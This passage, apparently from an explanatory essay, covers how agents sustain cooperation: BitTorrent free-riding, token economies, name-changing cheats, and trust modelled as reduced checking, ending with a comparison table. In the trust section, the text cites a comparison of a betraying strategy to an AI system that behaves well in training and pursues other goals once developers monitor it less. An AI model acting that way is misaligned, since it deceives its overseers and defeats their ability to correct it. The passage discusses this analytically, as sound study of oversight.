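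Piatek and colleagues also tested a network of 350 computers that all used BitTyrant. Downloads became faster overall as long as users still gave away their spare capacity. But when the fastest users withheld any capacity that didn't speed up their own downloads, the average download time for a slow user rose from 314 to 733 seconds. Even users that could upload 100 kilobytes a second took 190 seconds instead of 108. The researchers conclude that BitTorrent worked well mainly because a few fast users gave much more than the rule required, and because most people didn't try to cheat.

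Newcomers also had a harder start with BitTyrant, because it favours users that send data fast and leaves newcomers to depend on spare capacity. It isn't clear that a selfish user has any reason to bring back free uploads.

*BitTorrent is an Auction* proposes that users divide their bandwidth in proportion to what each partner sends. A user that sent 15 instead of 100 would then get less in return. In the paper's model, nobody can gain by manipulating this rule. But under a strictly proportional rule, a newcomer that has sent nothing would get nothing, so someone would have to give it its first pieces without getting anything in return.

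### One account for everybody

If agents use tokens, B can earn a token by helping C and spend it on help from A. A only needs to know that B can pay. The help is no longer a favour in the sense used here, because it has an agreed price.

Kash and colleagues retell the story of a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington, where parents paid each other with coupons worth half an hour of babysitting. At first there were too few coupons, so couples saved them and went out less, which made coupons even harder to earn. The cooperative issued more, and couples became happier to spend them. But it eventually issued so many that most couples felt rich and saw no reason to spend an evening babysitting, so those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

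The same thing happens in a mathematical model. In each round, one agent needs a job done and pays one token to the agent that does it. An agent works only if it has fewer than a certain number of tokens, because the more it has, the longer it will be before it needs another.

Suppose an agent needs help once per period, values help 0.9 times as much for each period it has to wait, and doesn't expect to earn any more tokens. With the usual numbers, it stops working once it has ten tokens, because an eleventh would bring help too late to be worth the work. A should stop helping once B owes it ten favours for the same reason.

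If there are too few tokens, many agents have none to exchange for help. Suppose all agents are alike and stop working once they have ten tokens. If they have five each on average, every holding from zero to ten is equally common in the model, so one agent in eleven has no tokens. If they have two on average, about a third have none. When an agent with no tokens asks for help, the request goes unmet, and the group loses the 2 that the help would have added.

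Adding tokens therefore helps at first. But if agents averaged ten tokens, they would all have as many as they wanted and nobody would work. The system fails even before that point, because agents that expect to earn tokens easily in future have less reason to work now. As some stop working, the rest can earn tokens more easily, so they can stop sooner too. Kash and colleagues prove that there is a critical number of tokens per agent above which nobody works at all. The group does best just below this number, so a small error by whoever sets the supply can stop all exchange. Letting prices rise would probably prevent the crash, but changing prices can cause other problems, such as speculation.

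Generous agents have the same effect as extra tokens. They make ordinary agents better off until the system crashes, but they also make it crash at a lower number of tokens. Agents that hoard tokens have the opposite effect.

One agent's mistaken refusal matters much less than under tit-for-tat, because nobody retaliates. Closed circles are also less of a problem, because a group that pools its tokens has to work less often, which usually makes it easier for outsiders to earn.

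### Starting again under a new name

If B can return under a new name, it can escape its debts. With the numbers used earlier for Sen's balance rule, if B has taken 8 more from A than it has given back, it has an 8% chance of getting a favour that costs 2, compared with 82% under a new name. A doesn't know that the stranger is B, so it can't prevent this by watching B more closely and can only offer strangers less.

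Some BitTorrent programs were less likely to give free uploads to users who had taken more than they gave, but users could erase their record by reconnecting under a new identifier. Piatek and colleagues note that programs could prevent this by remembering internet addresses.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate what this does to genuine newcomers. In their model, agents meet at random, and each can give up 1 unit to give the other 2. Everyone can see what each name has done. If names are permanent, agents can cooperate almost fully by refusing to help anyone that broke the rules in the previous round. If agents can change names at will, a cheat can refuse to help and then return under a new name, looking like a newcomer.

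Agents can deter this by making newcomers "pay their dues" by helping established agents, which sometimes give nothing back. Cheating gains an agent 1 and being refused as a newcomer loses it 2, so refusing newcomers about half the time is enough if few agents leave each round. Dues reduce the average payoff by about 5% if a tenth of the agents are replaced each round, and by 11% if a fifth are.

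Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large population where agents occasionally make mistakes. For example, if everyone threatened to stop helping for good after a single refusal, the threat would deter cheats without harming newcomers, but the first mistake would end all cooperation.

An entry fee would discourage agents from taking new names, but a fee large enough to deter rich agents might exclude poor ones. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym in each community. An intermediary would certify that nobody gets two, and encryption would stop it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Others could then trust newcomers from the start, because a cheat couldn't return under a new name.

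Kash and colleagues recommend that newcomers to a token system start with no tokens, so that nobody can gain by leaving and rejoining. Agents that can't borrow also have no debts to escape by leaving. Loans would help agents that have run out of tokens, but a borrower might disappear without repaying. A cheat can still benefit from using extra names, which make it more likely to be chosen for work that earns tokens.

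### When a good record leads to fewer checks

If past help makes A confident in B, A may check B's actions less often. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduction in checking. In its model, checking whether a partner helped lowers an agent's payoff. An agent using the trusting strategy starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round. Once its partner's acts of help outnumber its refusals by a set margin (three in the main simulations), the agent helps and checks in only a quarter of rounds on average. If it catches a refusal, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

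With an honest partner, this strategy checks about 15 times in 50 rounds, whereas tit-for-tat checks every round. It is also less likely to start a feud, because it misses any mistake its partner makes in a round it doesn't check.

Perret and colleagues simulated 100 agents that could copy more successful strategies. An agent using the betraying strategy helps until it has earned its partner's trust and then always refuses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy was still the most common when checking on a partner reduced an agent's payoff by a moderate amount. The agents also cooperated more when both the trusting and betraying strategies were available than when neither was.

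However, trusting agents need to keep checking fairly often. By the model's formula, a betrayer in a 50-round game can expect about 4 rounds of unreturned help if its partner checks a quarter of the time, but about 21 if the partner checks only one round in 25. Such infrequent checking reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in milder games.

This gives A a reason to limit how far it relies on B's record. A betrayer and an honest partner have identical records until A stops checking, so A can't tell them apart by looking at more past help. Perret and colleagues compare the betrayer to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once its developers monitor it less. Owing B a favour gives A no reason to check less, since A can return an hour of help and still check B's work.

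The table compares how the four rules can fail.

| Rule | Newcomers | Mistakes | How cheats profit | Closed circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore favours | Get full help at once | Have no lasting effect | Take help and never give any | Past favours create none |
| Count favours as evidence | Need someone to try them out | Lower an agent's rating | Earn trust, then betray it; spread false reports | Form if agents use only proven partners |
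| Keep pairwise balances | Get small favours at first | Change one balance | Take a first favour from each agent, then change names | Form as partners build up credit with each other |
| Use tokens | Must work before they can ask for help | Matter little, unless there are too many or too few tokens | Use extra names to get more paid work | Are mostly harmless to outsiders |
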